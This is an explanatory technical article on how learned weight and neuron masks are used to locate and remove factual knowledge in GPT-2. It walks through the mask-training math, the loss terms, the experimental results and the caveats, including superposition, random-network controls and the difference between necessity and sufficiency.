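# Locating factual knowledge in transformer weights with learned masks: neuron masks, weight masks and random controls

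## Facts, weights and neurons in a transformer

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the model predicts real text well. The model also learns facts during training, so that it completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", even though nobody entered that fact or can simply read it off the weights.

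Localisation means trying to identify the parts of a model that a fact depends on. Researchers do this partly because knowing which weights a fact depends on might let them correct or remove it without retraining the whole model. One method uses a learned mask, a set of zeros and ones that marks a small share of the weights for deletion. Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues trained such masks for OpenAI's GPT-2 models in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* (2023). They deleted the marked weights and checked whether the model lost the chosen facts and little else.

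### Asking a model for a fact

Researchers usually write a fact as a triplet of head, relation and tail, such as (cafe, IsA, restaurant). A template turns the triplet into a sentence, "A cafe is a restaurant", and the test leaves off the last word for the model to predict. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, built the LAMA probe from such sentences and scored each model by how highly it ranked the correct word among a fixed list of words. Models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so experimenters often keep only facts whose tail is a single token.

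The simplest measure is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. Rank is that token's place when all candidates stand in order of probability, with 1 at the top. Perplexity condenses a whole set of facts into one number. If the model gives the correct tokens of $N$ facts the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

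If a model assigns three facts probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, their product is 0.001 and the cube root of that is 0.1. The perplexity is therefore 1/0.1 = 10, the same as for a model that always chose uniformly at random among ten words. If deleting some weights lowers the third probability to 0.00002 and the other two stay the same, the perplexity rises tenfold to 100, even though only one fact has collapsed. We therefore cannot tell from a single perplexity for a set of facts how many of them the model lost.

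"Knowing" a fact also means less here than the word suggests. On the seven small sets of facts that Bayazit and colleagues drew from WordNet, a dictionary-like database of word meanings, the smallest GPT-2 had perplexities between about 52 and 300 before they deleted anything. The correct word ranked about 45th on average. Blind guessing over GPT-2's vocabulary would give a perplexity of about 50,000, so the model did far better than chance, but it would often have answered wrongly.

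A high score does not necessarily reflect knowledge of the fact, either. Safavi and Koutra's *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) reviews evidence that BERT, a Google model that fills in blanks, can guess answers from shallow cues in the wording, and that its accuracy drops steeply when testers add an irrelevant statement or a negation.

Whether a model can produce a fact also depends on the format of the question. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested 105 training snapshots of the open model OLMo-3-7B on the same facts in six formats, such as fill-in-the-blank, open question and multiple choice. If the model drew on one common store, it should be able to produce a fact it knew in one format in any other format it had already mastered. It failed to do so in 47.9% of the 1,031 cases they tested. An experiment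 that uses one sentence format therefore measures knowledge of the fact in that format, and the model may still be able to produce the fact in others.

### The matrices, and what a deletion removes

A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them. A layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP, also called a "feed-forward layer"), whose matrices contain nearly all of the layer's weights.

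Attention moves information between positions in the text. The query and key matrices each produce a vector for every position, and the match between one position's query and another position's key determines how much information flows from the second to the first. The value matrix produces this information, and the output matrix converts it into the vector that the layer adds. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own share of these matrices.

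The MLP processes each position separately. Its first matrix $W_1$ maps the vector $h$ to a wider hidden layer, and a simple function $\sigma$ is applied to each hidden value. ReLU, for example, replaces negative values with zero. The second matrix $W_2$ then maps the result back to the original width. If we omit small constant terms, $\text{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h)$. In the standard design, with vectors of width $d$, each layer has $4d^2$ weights in its attention matrices and $8d^2$ in its two MLP matrices.

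Each of these matrices does the same kind of arithmetic, which a 3 by 3 example can show:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\1&3&1\\0&4&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4\\10\\14\end{pmatrix}$$

A weight is one number in the matrix. The 4 in the bottom row connects the second input to the third output. Setting it to zero makes the outputs 4, 10 and 6. Only the third output changes, because the second input still reaches the first two. A neuron is one input or hidden unit of a layer, together with all the weights attached to it there. The second input, whose value is 2, is attached to the weights in the middle column (1, 3, 4). Setting that whole column to zero makes the outputs 2, 4 and 6, so every output loses the second input's contribution.

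Researchers call this kind of deletion an ablation. Zeroing the column has the same effect as holding the second input at zero, so Elhelo and colleagues can set a neuron's activation (its value on a given text) to zero and treat this as removing its parameters. In BERT-base, the second MLP matrix connects 3,072 hidden neurons to 768 outputs, so deleting one neuron there deletes 768 weights. The kind of neuron mask that Bayazit and colleagues use groups weights only within a single matrix. If it removes an input from the first MLP matrix, the attention matrices still receive that coordinate of the vector.

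### MLP layers as key-value memories

Much of the search for facts has concentrated on the MLPs, largely because of a reading that Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed. They wrote the MLP as a sum over its hidden neurons:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here the key $k_i$ is the vector of weights into hidden neuron $i$, and the value $v_i$ is the vector of weights out of it. These are unrelated to the keys and values of attention. When the input resembles the key, the neuron activates and adds its value vector, scaled by its activation, to the output. Deleting a hidden neuron from the second matrix removes its value vector.

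To find out what the keys respond to, they sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and collected the 25 text beginnings that activated each one most. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every key. Keys in the lower layers tended to respond to surface features, such as a text ending in "substitutes", and keys in the upper layers to topics, such as television shows. The evidence on the values is weaker. For up to 3.5% of neurons in the upper layers, the word that the value vector scored highest was the word that followed the key's most activating text. This is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but most neurons showed no match.

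A layer's output usually combines the contributions of many neurons. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-ranked word differed from that of every individual neuron in it. Geva and colleagues describe the output as a composition of many memories, so one neuron does not necessarily carry one fact. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses the key-value formula as the starting point for a comparison with sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to split a model's activations into more readable parts.

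### Two earlier ways of locating facts

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the hidden MLP neurons that express a given fact in BERT. Their method, integrated gradients, scores one neuron at a time. It raises the neuron's activation from zero to its normal value $\bar a_i$ in 20 steps, measures at each step how sensitive the probability $P$ of the correct answer is to a small change in the activation, and adds up the results:

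$$\text{Attr}(a_i) = \bar a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar a_i)}{\partial a_i}\, d\alpha$$

The integral equals the difference between $P$ at the normal activation and $P$ at zero, so the score estimates how much switching off that neuron alone would lower $P$. For each wording of the fact, they kept neurons that scored above a fifth of the highest score. They then kept only those that recurred across most wordings, reasoning that a neuron tied to the fact should not depend on the phrasing.

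About four neurons per fact remained. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, against 1.5% for comparison neurons chosen only for high activation. The effect is clear but modest, since a probability of 0.5 would fall only to about 0.36. Erasing a whole relation worked better. Zeroing the value vectors of the 20 neurons that recurred most often among place-of-birth facts roughly doubled perplexity on those facts, from 1,450 to 2,996, while perplexity on other relations rose only from 120.3 to 121.6.

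*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, which restores activations instead of removing them. The method runs the model three times on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", whose correct continuation is "Seattle". The first run is normal, and the experimenters save every internal vector. In the second, they add random noise to the tokens of the subject, "Space Needle", which usually spoils the answer. The third run repeats the noise but restores one saved vector, at one layer and one position. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that vector carried information that mattered for the answer.

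Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that position, MLP outputs accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject. They modelled the whole second MLP matrix as the memory, whereas Dai and colleagues had picked out single neurons. The tracing identifies a step in the computation by layer and position, and in later experiments it did not predict where edits to a fact succeed.

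### Superposition

The search for knowledge neurons works best if each neuron has one function, but neurons often have several. In interpretability research, a feature is anything in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a recognisable concept. In superposition, a model stores more features than it has neurons, so one neuron takes part in several features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied superposition in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

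For example, a layer with two neurons can hold three features as directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first feature uses only the first neuron, but the other two features use that neuron as well. Deleting it removes the first feature and weakens the other two, so deleting neurons cannot remove the first feature alone. Bayazit and colleagues give this as a reason to mask individual weights as well as neurons. They grant that single weights may also serve several purposes, and that choosing freely among so many small units invites overfitting.

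It is unclear how much superposition large language models contain. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over from their toy networks to real ones, but were much less sure about its detailed geometry. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition as a hypothesis in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts are common, but they can also arise in a network with enough neurons to give every feature its own.

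### Three meanings of "stored here"

"The fact is stored in these weights" can mean that removing the weights destroys the fact. A deletion experiment tests this claim of necessity directly. If the experimenter also checks facts that should survive, the experiment also tests specificity, which is whether the deletion damages only the target fact.

The sentence can also mean that the part is sufficient to produce the fact. Deleting the part does not test sufficiency. Elhelo and colleagues test it by replacing the subject of the question with meaningless placeholder tokens, inserting the activations that the selected parts had on the original question, and checking whether the model gives the original answer.

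Saying that a fact is located in certain weights can also mean that training stored the fact there. This is hard to establish for an ordinary model because training adjusts all the weights together. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ensured it by choosing 10% of a model's value vectors at random, freezing everything else, and training the model on facts about invented authors. Whatever the model learned about them had to go into the chosen vectors.

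A part of a model can be necessary for recalling a fact that is stored elsewhere. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers on random pairings of subjects and attributes. The models stored the facts in the subjects' embeddings (their input vectors), and the MLP learned only to select the attribute that the question asked for. When the researchers froze the MLP and gave the subjects suitable new embeddings, the model answered questions about new facts without further training. Deleting such an MLP would presumably ruin recall even though it holds none of the facts. Control facts can expose this if they share the target fact's relation, since deleting a selector for one relation might not affect recall for others. In the WordNet experiments of Bayazit and colleagues, the target and control facts all use the relation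 IsA.

A fact may also survive the deletion of weights that do encode it, because transformers can hold the same information in several places, as Barez and colleagues point out. Testing whether weights are sufficient to express a fact can mislead too. Bayazit and colleagues also trained a mask solely to find weights that could express the target facts by themselves. It found a small set, but removing that set damaged the control facts along with the targets. They suspect that some subnetworks of this kind can compute the right answer in isolation even if the full model doesn't rely on them to produce it.

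## How a mask is learned over frozen weights

The upper six layers of the smallest GPT-2 contain about 42 million attention and MLP weights, and a mask either selects or excludes each one. There are too many combinations to try them all. Gradient descent can search through millions of numbers, but it works by small adjustments, which are impossible for a value that must be zero or one. Bayazit and colleagues therefore give each weight a probability of selection. Gradient descent adjusts the probabilities, and the program turns them into zeros and ones each time it runs the model. The technique comes from *Are Neural Nets Modular?* by Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020).

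### From a trainable number to a zero or a one

The pretrained weights $\theta$ stay frozen throughout. Each weight $\theta_i$ that the mask may select gets one trainable number $l_i$, and the sigmoid function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ converts this number into a probability. At every training step the program draws two random numbers $U_1$ and $U_2$ between 0 and 1 for each weight and computes a score:

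$$s_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{l_i - \ln(\ln U_1/\ln U_2)}{\tau}\right)$$

The score $s_i$ is a Gumbel-sigmoid sample, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how close the scores are to 0 or 1. If $s_i$ is above 0.5, the mask value $m_i$ is 1 and the weight belongs to the candidate subnetwork. Otherwise $m_i$ is 0. The remaining model runs with the weights $(1-m_i)\,\theta_i$, which sets the selected weights to zero.

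Bayazit and colleagues start every weight at a probability of 0.45, which corresponds to $l_i = \ln(0.45/0.55) = -0.201$. Suppose the draws are $U_1 = 0.7$ and $U_2 = 0.4$. Their logarithms are −0.357 and −0.916, the ratio is 0.389, and the logarithm of that ratio is −0.944. With $\tau = 1$, the score is $\sigma(-0.201 + 0.944) = \sigma(0.743) = 0.68$. The mask selects the weight, so the remaining model runs without it. If the draws are swapped, the noise changes sign, the score is $\sigma(-1.144) = 0.24$, and the weight stays in the model.

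Csordás and colleagues prove that the chance of selection is exactly $\sigma(l_i)$. The score exceeds 0.5 when $l_i > \ln(\ln U_1/\ln U_2)$, which rearranges to $U_1 > U_2^{\,e^{l_i}}$. For a given value $u$ of $U_2$, this happens with probability $1 - u^{\,e^{l_i}}$, and averaging over all values of $u$ gives

$$P(m_i = 1) = \int_0^1 \left(1 - u^{\,e^{l_i}}\right) du = 1 - \frac{1}{1+e^{l_i}} = \sigma(l_i).$$

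The temperature drops out, so it is set to 1. After training, sampling stops, and the final mask selects every weight whose probability is above 0.5.

A search that starts at 0.45 begins with an empty subnetwork under that final rule, and Bayazit and colleagues describe it this way. But the first sampled mask should select about 45% of the maskable weights, by the result above. The early steps therefore presumably run a badly damaged model, and much of the search consists of learning which weights to restore.

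Csordás and colleagues threshold the scores rather than multiplying the weights by them directly, because a mask that can scale weights can change the function the network computes. A mask of zeros and ones can only keep or remove each weight, although the last part of this section shows that even this gives it considerable power.

### Getting a gradient through the threshold

A tiny change in $l_i$ almost never pushes the score across 0.5. The mask value therefore stays the same, its derivative is zero, and gradient descent has nothing to work with. The straight-through estimator gets around this by using the hard value when the model runs and the soft score when the program computes derivatives:

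$$m_i = \big[\mathbb{1}_{s_i > 0.5} - s_i\big]_{\text{detach}} + s_i$$

$\mathbb{1}_{s_i>0.5}$ is 1 if the score is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. "Detach" means that the program treats the bracket as a constant when it differentiates. In the example with a score of 0.68, the bracket is 0.32 and the sum is 1. Because the bracket is treated as a constant, the derivative of the sum is just the derivative of the score, $s_i(1-s_i) = 0.22$.

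Suppose this weight has the value 0.3, and the loss (the quantity that training minimizes) rises by 0.5 for each unit increase in the weight in use. Selecting the weight changes it from 0.3 to 0, so the estimated gradient for the mask value is $-0.3 \times 0.5 = -0.15$. The estimated gradient for $l_i$ is $-0.15 \times 0.22 = -0.033$. A plain gradient step with a learning rate of 0.2 then raises $l_i$ from −0.201 to −0.194 and the probability of selection from 0.450 to 0.452. Over thousands of steps, weights whose removal tends to lower the loss become more likely to be selected. Bayazit and colleagues use this learning rate with AdamW, a version of gradient descent that rescales each step, so their steps differ in size.

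A weight that the mask leaves alone on a given step still gets a gradient, because its score (say, 0.24) also has a nonzero derivative, so it can enter the subnetwork later. All these gradients are approximations, but Csordás and colleagues point out that the errors do not build up from layer to layer, because the mask acts directly on the weights and each gradient path passes through at most one threshold.

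### The four losses

The loss adds up four terms with weights $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_4$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{suppress}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{control facts}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \lambda_4 \mathcal{L}_{\text{sparsity}}$$

Three of them use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution $q$ is from a reference distribution $p$:

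$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \parallel q) = \sum_v p_v \ln\frac{p_v}{q_v}$$

It is zero when the two are equal.

The suppression loss applies to the target facts. It measures how far the remaining model's prediction is from the uniform distribution, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. With a vocabulary of four words, a model that gives the correct word 0.97 and the others 0.01 each has a loss of 2.08. If it gives the correct word 0.4 and the others 0.2 each, the loss falls to 0.05. A model that gives 0.97 to a wrong word also has a loss of 2.08, because the formula does not include the correct answer. The search therefore aims to find weights whose removal makes the model uncertain, rather than confidently wrong.

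The loss for control facts instead penalizes the remaining model when its word probabilities differ from the original model's, even where the original model was wrong. The loss for ordinary text does the same for passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Without these two terms, a search could suppress the target facts by damaging the model's predictions on every sentence of the same form, or its English altogether.

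The sparsity loss is the average selection probability over all $N$ maskable weights, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sigma(l_i)$. It starts at 0.45, and minimizing it favors masks that select fewer weights.

Bayazit and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ to 1.5 and both $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ to 1. The sparsity weight $\lambda_4$ stays at 2 for the first half of training and then rises steadily to 3, so the pressure to return weights to the model is greatest near the end.

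They also tested the effect of leaving out each loss term, using three sets of target facts and two searches for each. Without the suppression loss, removing the selected weights lowered perplexity on the target facts by 7.2, so the model became slightly better at them. Without the control facts, the search suppressed the targets very strongly, but perplexity on control facts rose by 1,697.5, against 1.6 with the full loss. Without the ordinary text, perplexity on text rose by 25.9 instead of 0.5. The control facts are therefore mostly what keeps the deletion specific, and any claim that a subnetwork is specific depends heavily on which control facts the experimenters chose.

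The balance between the terms also matters. In a small test with two sets of target facts, one term had a weight of 3 and the others 1. With the emphasis on suppression, target perplexity rose by 682 for one set and 24,351 for the other, with almost no change on the control facts. With the emphasis on ordinary text, target perplexity changed by −7.8 and 42.4. More suppression did not cause more collateral damage here, but two sets and a single random seed are weak evidence, especially when the results differ by a factor of 35.

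### Running the search

The search takes 40,000 steps for GPT-2 small, 50,000 for the medium and large models, and 60,000 for GPT-2 XL. Each step on the small model uses all the target facts, 250 control facts and ten passages of 512 tokens. A WordNet target set has only 11 to 19 facts, so the search uses each of them 40,000 times, compared with roughly a thousand times for each of the 9,751 control facts. With this much repetition, a mask could easily fit the exact sentences used in training.

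Bayazit and colleagues save checkpoints while training the mask and look for one that raises perplexity by at least 35 on the target facts, but by no more than 5 on control facts and 1 on ordinary text. If no checkpoint passes, they loosen the limits on side effects over three more rounds, up to 15 on control facts and 4 on text, though the minimum for the target facts also rises, to 50. If none passes then either, they use the last checkpoint. Most of the masks in the published averages had therefore already passed a test of suppression and specificity, so the averages are less informative about what a search produces at an arbitrary stopping point.

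### One mask value for a whole neuron

The same procedure can mask neurons. All the weights in a linear layer that have the same input neuron then share one trainable number, one sample and one mask value. For the 3 by 3 matrix in the previous section, this reduces the mask from nine values to three, one per column, and the number of possible deletions from $2^9 = 512$ to $2^3 = 8$. In GPT-2 small, the first MLP matrix of a layer has 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, so a neuron mask has 768 values instead of 2.4 million.

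The losses and the threshold stay the same. The gradient for a neuron's number is now the sum of the contributions from all its weights, so a neuron moves towards selection only if removing its weights as a group lowers the loss. A neuron mask can select only whole columns, so a weight mask can reproduce any neuron mask. Any difference between their results must therefore come from this restriction or from how well gradient descent handles the much larger number of decisions in a weight mask.

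### Parts of the model that the mask cannot select

Bayazit and colleagues never mask the embeddings, the output layer that turns the final vector into word scores, the biases (constants that a layer adds to its outputs), or the layer normalisation parameters, which rescale the vectors between steps. They cite *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models* by Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2020), in which masking the biases and layer normalisation did not improve BERT's results. Zhao and colleagues left the embeddings unmasked partly to save memory, since these make up about 21% of BERT-base, and partly because they believed the embeddings hold general word meanings that every task needs.

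These reasons are sensible for adapting a model to a task but weaker for locating a fact. In the one-layer transformers that Ravfogel and colleagues studied, the facts were in the subjects' embeddings, so a mask that excludes embeddings could not have located them.

The mask also covers only the upper half of the layers. Earlier studies had found that the lower layers handle basic features of language, which a model may need to express any fact. Bayazit and colleagues tested this restriction on four sets of target facts, with two searches each. When the mask could select weights in all twelve layers of GPT-2 small, control perplexity rose by 11.8, and on average only about one checkpoint per search met the criteria. With the upper six layers, perplexity rose by 0.4 and about 104 checkpoints per search met the criteria. The upper three layers did about as well, but the researchers chose six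 to cover more of the model.

This shows that the search works better in the upper half, but it doesn't show that the facts are there. Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL had pointed to layer 15, which is in the lower half of that model, so a mask restricted to the upper half could not have selected any weights in that layer. The sparsity percentages also count only weights in the upper layers. A sparsity of 98.6% means that the mask selected 1.4% of the weights in those layers' attention and MLP matrices, which is about 600,000 weights in GPT-2 small.

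### Earlier uses of masks

Frankle and Carbin's *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018) popularized the idea that a small part of a network can perform about as well as the whole. To learn about training, they trained a network, deleted the smallest weights, reset the others to their values from before training, and trained again. The reduced networks reached an accuracy comparable to that of the original.

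Zhao and colleagues trained masks by gradient descent as a replacement for fine-tuning. For each new task, they kept the weights of BERT and two related models fixed and learned which weights to switch off. Across eleven tasks, this worked about as well as fine-tuning, and a saved mask took up about 3% of the memory of a fine-tuned copy.

*Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) used masks to analyse a trained model instead of adapting it. To find out whether a model encodes a property such as grammatical structure, researchers usually train a small classifier on its internal vectors, but the classifier may learn the task by itself. Cao and colleagues searched for a part of BERT that performs the task with a very simple classifier on top. They tried nine granularities, from whole matrices down to single weights. Masks with only 72 decisions, one for each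 768 by 768 matrix, did well at labelling parts of speech and parsing. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) uses their method with its original formulas.

Csordás and colleagues had already used masks in 2020 to test whether networks divide into modules. They trained a small recurrent network to add two separate pairs of numbers and learned a mask for each pair. When they deleted the weights kept by one pair's mask, accuracy on that pair fell from 100% to 2%, while accuracy on the other pair stayed at 100%.

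For factual knowledge, the closest predecessor is *Specializing Pre-trained Language Models for Better Relational Reasoning via Network Pruning* by Ren and Zhu (2022). They found subnetworks that could represent commonsense relations and generalised better than the full models. Bayazit and colleagues describe these masks as coarse because they covered large portions of ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. Bayazit and colleagues instead target a few dozen facts or fewer, and train each mask so that the remaining model fails on those facts.

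### Training a mask to express the facts

Most of the earlier masks kept the weights that were good at a task. Bayazit and colleagues tried this for facts as well. In their alternative objective, the model runs with only the selected weights in the maskable layers, and the loss rewards a high probability for the correct word:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{express}} = -\sum_{x} \ln f(x,\, m \odot \theta)$$

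Here $f$ is the probability of the correct word for the target fact $x$, and $m \odot \theta$ means that each weight is multiplied by its mask value. They then deleted the selected weights from the full model, as with the other masks. The table shows how this changed GPT-2 small's perplexity, averaged over three sets of facts and two searches per set.

| Objective | Weights selected | Target facts | Control facts | Ordinary text |
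|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression, maintenance and sparsity | 1.4% | +378.1 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| Expression only | 0.2% | +154.0 | +83.5 | +4.0 |
| All of these together | 4.3% | +909.2 | −0.5 | +1.0 |

The expression-only mask reaches 99.8% sparsity, so about 85,000 weights in the upper half, together with the untouched lower half, are enough to express the target facts. The full model also depends on these weights to some extent, because removing them raises perplexity on the targets. But removing them also raises perplexity on the control facts by 83.5. This change varied widely between searches, from a fall of 4.2 to a rise of 234.9.

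The expression objective may not have caused all of this damage, because the expression-only loss does not protect the control facts, and the suppression search did far worse without that protection. The combined objective is more informative. It protects the control facts but has to select three times as many weights as the suppression search. This result is why Bayazit and colleagues suspect that such masks can pick out weights the full model does not rely on. Masks trained in 2026 on larger models include one loss for necessity and another for sufficiency.

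### Masks that make untrained networks work

A mask can find weights that compute an answer even if the model never computed it that way. Suppose four frozen weights of 1.3, −0.8, 0.7 and 2.4 all multiply the same input $x$, and the network adds the results. Its output is $3.6x$. A mask that keeps only 1.3 and 0.7 gives $2x$, so the masked network doubles its input. The search created this doubling by choosing which weights to keep, so the result does not show that the original network used those two weights to double numbers.

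Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, showed that this also happens on a larger scale, and concluded that masking is a form of training. They froze networks at their random starting weights, which held no information about the task, and trained only a mask. On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, a masked random network reached 95.3% accuracy, compared with 10% by chance and 97.7% after ordinary training of the same network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the best mask of this kind reached 65.4%, compared with 75.4% after ordinary training.

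In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) used ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs. They kept 30% of the weights of a large random network and reached 73.3% accuracy, the same as a smaller network with trained weights. They explain this by counting subnetworks. If $q$ is the chance that any one subnetwork works, the chance that none of $S$ subnetworks works is roughly $(1-q)^S$. Thirty weights allow about 1.07 billion subnetworks, so if $q$ is one in a hundred million, the chance that none works is about 2 in 100,000. The formula is only a rough guide because it treats overlapping subnetworks as independent, but a language model has enormously more subnetworks. There are more than $2^{800{,}000}$ ways to choose 0.2% of 42 million weights, and a WordNet target set has fewer than 20 facts.

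A mask search may be less able to create an ability in a trained network than in a random one. When Cao and colleagues ran their search on BERT with all its weights reset to random values, parsing accuracy fell from 86.9% to 39.8%. For part-of-speech tagging, the search still reached 87.5% with random layers and the original embeddings, against 93.4% for the trained model. The masks were concentrated in certain layers of the trained model but spread evenly across the random layers.

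Csordás and colleagues tested whether a mask creates a new computation by applying a finished mask to only half of a trained network. If it did, the masked half should no longer fit the unmasked half. In nearly every case accuracy fell only slightly. The exception was a network far larger than its task required, which they suspected had learned several parallel routes to the same answer. GPT-2 with a dozen target facts may well resemble this exception more than the other cases.

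Training a mask for removal avoids part of the problem, because it tests whether the full model still predicts the fact without the selected weights. But this search can also select weights that have little to do with storing the fact. Suppose the correct word has a score of 4 and its only rival has a score of 1, because one weight contributes 6 to the rival and another contributes −5. The correct word then has a probability of 95%. Deleting the weight that contributes −5 raises the rival's score to 6 and lowers the correct word's probability to 12%, although the weights that produce the correct word's score are all still in place.

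## Removing the selected weights from GPT-2

Bayazit and colleagues ran the search on ten small sets of facts. Averaged over the seven sets from WordNet, their masks removed 1.4% of the weights in the upper half of GPT-2 small, and perplexity on the target facts rose by 590.9, from 162.4 to about 753. Perplexity fell by 0.2 on control facts and rose by 0.5 on ordinary text. The average effect looks strong and specific, but results differed widely between the sets, and a rise in perplexity is a poor guide to how much knowledge the model lost.

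### The facts and their wording

To build a target set, Bayazit and colleagues picked a starting concept at random and followed its links in the database for up to three steps. The WordNet sets contain facts such as "A chart is a map". The three ConceptNet sets start from fruit, sun and swimming. They have 36 to 40 facts each, cover 12 to 15 relations, and include sentences such as "A fruit can be eaten". For every fact, the researchers tried several templates and kept the one that gave the correct word the highest probability.

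The control facts come from the rest of the same database, excluding any fact that shares an entity with a target set. The published control results use facts held out of the search, 50 for WordNet and 606 for ConceptNet. The target results use the same facts used to train the mask and, in the main experiment, the same sentences.

Excluding shared entities keeps the two training goals from conflicting, but it weakens the test of specificity. The location set has 19 facts and only seven different tails. A mask could raise perplexity on this set just by making the model less likely to end such sentences with those seven words, whatever the subject. This would not show up in the control facts, because none of them has those tails, and it would show up in ordinary text only if the deletion also affected the words in normal prose.

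### Results for the smallest model

The table shows the change in perplexity for each set over three searches with different random seeds. The last column gives the average change in the natural logarithm of the correct word's probability.

| Target set | Facts | Perplexity before | Average rise | Smallest and largest rise | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| building | 11 | 51.9 | 62.3 | 13.2 to 114.1 | −0.7 |
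| communication | 16 | 96.3 | 104.8 | 61.1 to 165.9 | −0.7 |
| change | 13 | 109.7 | 567.2 | 38.7 to 1,405.6 | −1.4 |
| statement | 16 | 170.2 | 152.5 | 53.5 to 248.7 | −0.6 |
| location | 19 | 198.0 | 810.5 | 469.2 to 1,200.7 | −1.6 |
| representation | 12 | 210.7 | 221.8 | 115.5 to 334.4 | −0.7 |
| magnitude | 12 | 299.9 | 2,216.9 | 1,730.7 to 2,665.1 | −2.1 |
| fruit (ConceptNet) | 36 | 381.6 | 743.9 | 300.8 to 1,462.1 | −1.0 |
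| sun (ConceptNet) | 36 | 387.5 | 888.4 | 521.0 to 1,240.1 | −1.2 |
| swimming (ConceptNet) | 40 | 517.8 | 276.8 | 240.9 to 335.4 | −0.4 |

The "magnitude" set alone accounts for more than half of the average rise in perplexity across the WordNet sets. Without it, the average rise is 320, and the median set rose by 222. The random seed also matters a great deal, since the three searches for "change" differ by a factor of 36. One search for "building" raised perplexity by only 13.2, below the minimum of 35 for an acceptable checkpoint, so the researchers presumably had to use the last checkpoint.

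The side effects were much more consistent. For every set, perplexity rose on average by no more than 3.2 on control facts and 0.8 on ordinary text. Random masks of the same size raised target perplexity on the WordNet sets by only 24.3. Masks over whole neurons damaged the control facts more than weight masks did.

### Larger GPT-2 models

Bayazit and colleagues repeated the experiment on larger models, using three of the WordNet sets (communication, location and representation) and two searches per set. Target perplexity on these sets rose by 256 in GPT-2 medium, 5,780 in GPT-2 large and 537 in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, compared with 379 in GPT-2 small. In each of the larger models, perplexity rose by about 3 on control facts and by at most 0.7 on text.

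The method works on models of different sizes, but the strength of the suppression shows no clear trend with model size. Most of the average increase in perplexity for the large model comes from the representation set, where one search raised perplexity by 3,042 and the other by 23,685. In the medium model, one search for the communication set failed to suppress the facts, and perplexity fell by 2.5. The mask for GPT-2 XL removes 0.7% of the weights, or about five million, compared with 1.4% for GPT-2 small.

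### What the mask removes without control facts

When the loss left out the control facts, removing the selected weights ruined the model's predictions on the control facts as well as the targets, although the search had selected only 0.2% of the maskable weights, about 85,000. Target perplexity rose by 21,141, but perplexity on ordinary text rose by just 0.2. Removing a very small group of weights from GPT-2 small can therefore ruin its predictions on sentences like "A cafe is a restaurant" in general, while barely affecting its predictions on other English text. These weights may contain none of the facts and instead help the model recognise what kind of word the sentence calls for, much like the MLPs that selected an attribute in the one-layer transformers of Ravfogel and colleagues.

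With the control facts included, the search selected seven times as many weights and raised target perplexity by only 378. It may have selected some of the additional weights because deleting them repairs damage that the other deletions do to the control facts. Deleting weights can improve predictions. When the researchers left out the suppression loss instead, the search removed 0.5% of the weights and perplexity on unseen control facts fell by 3.2.

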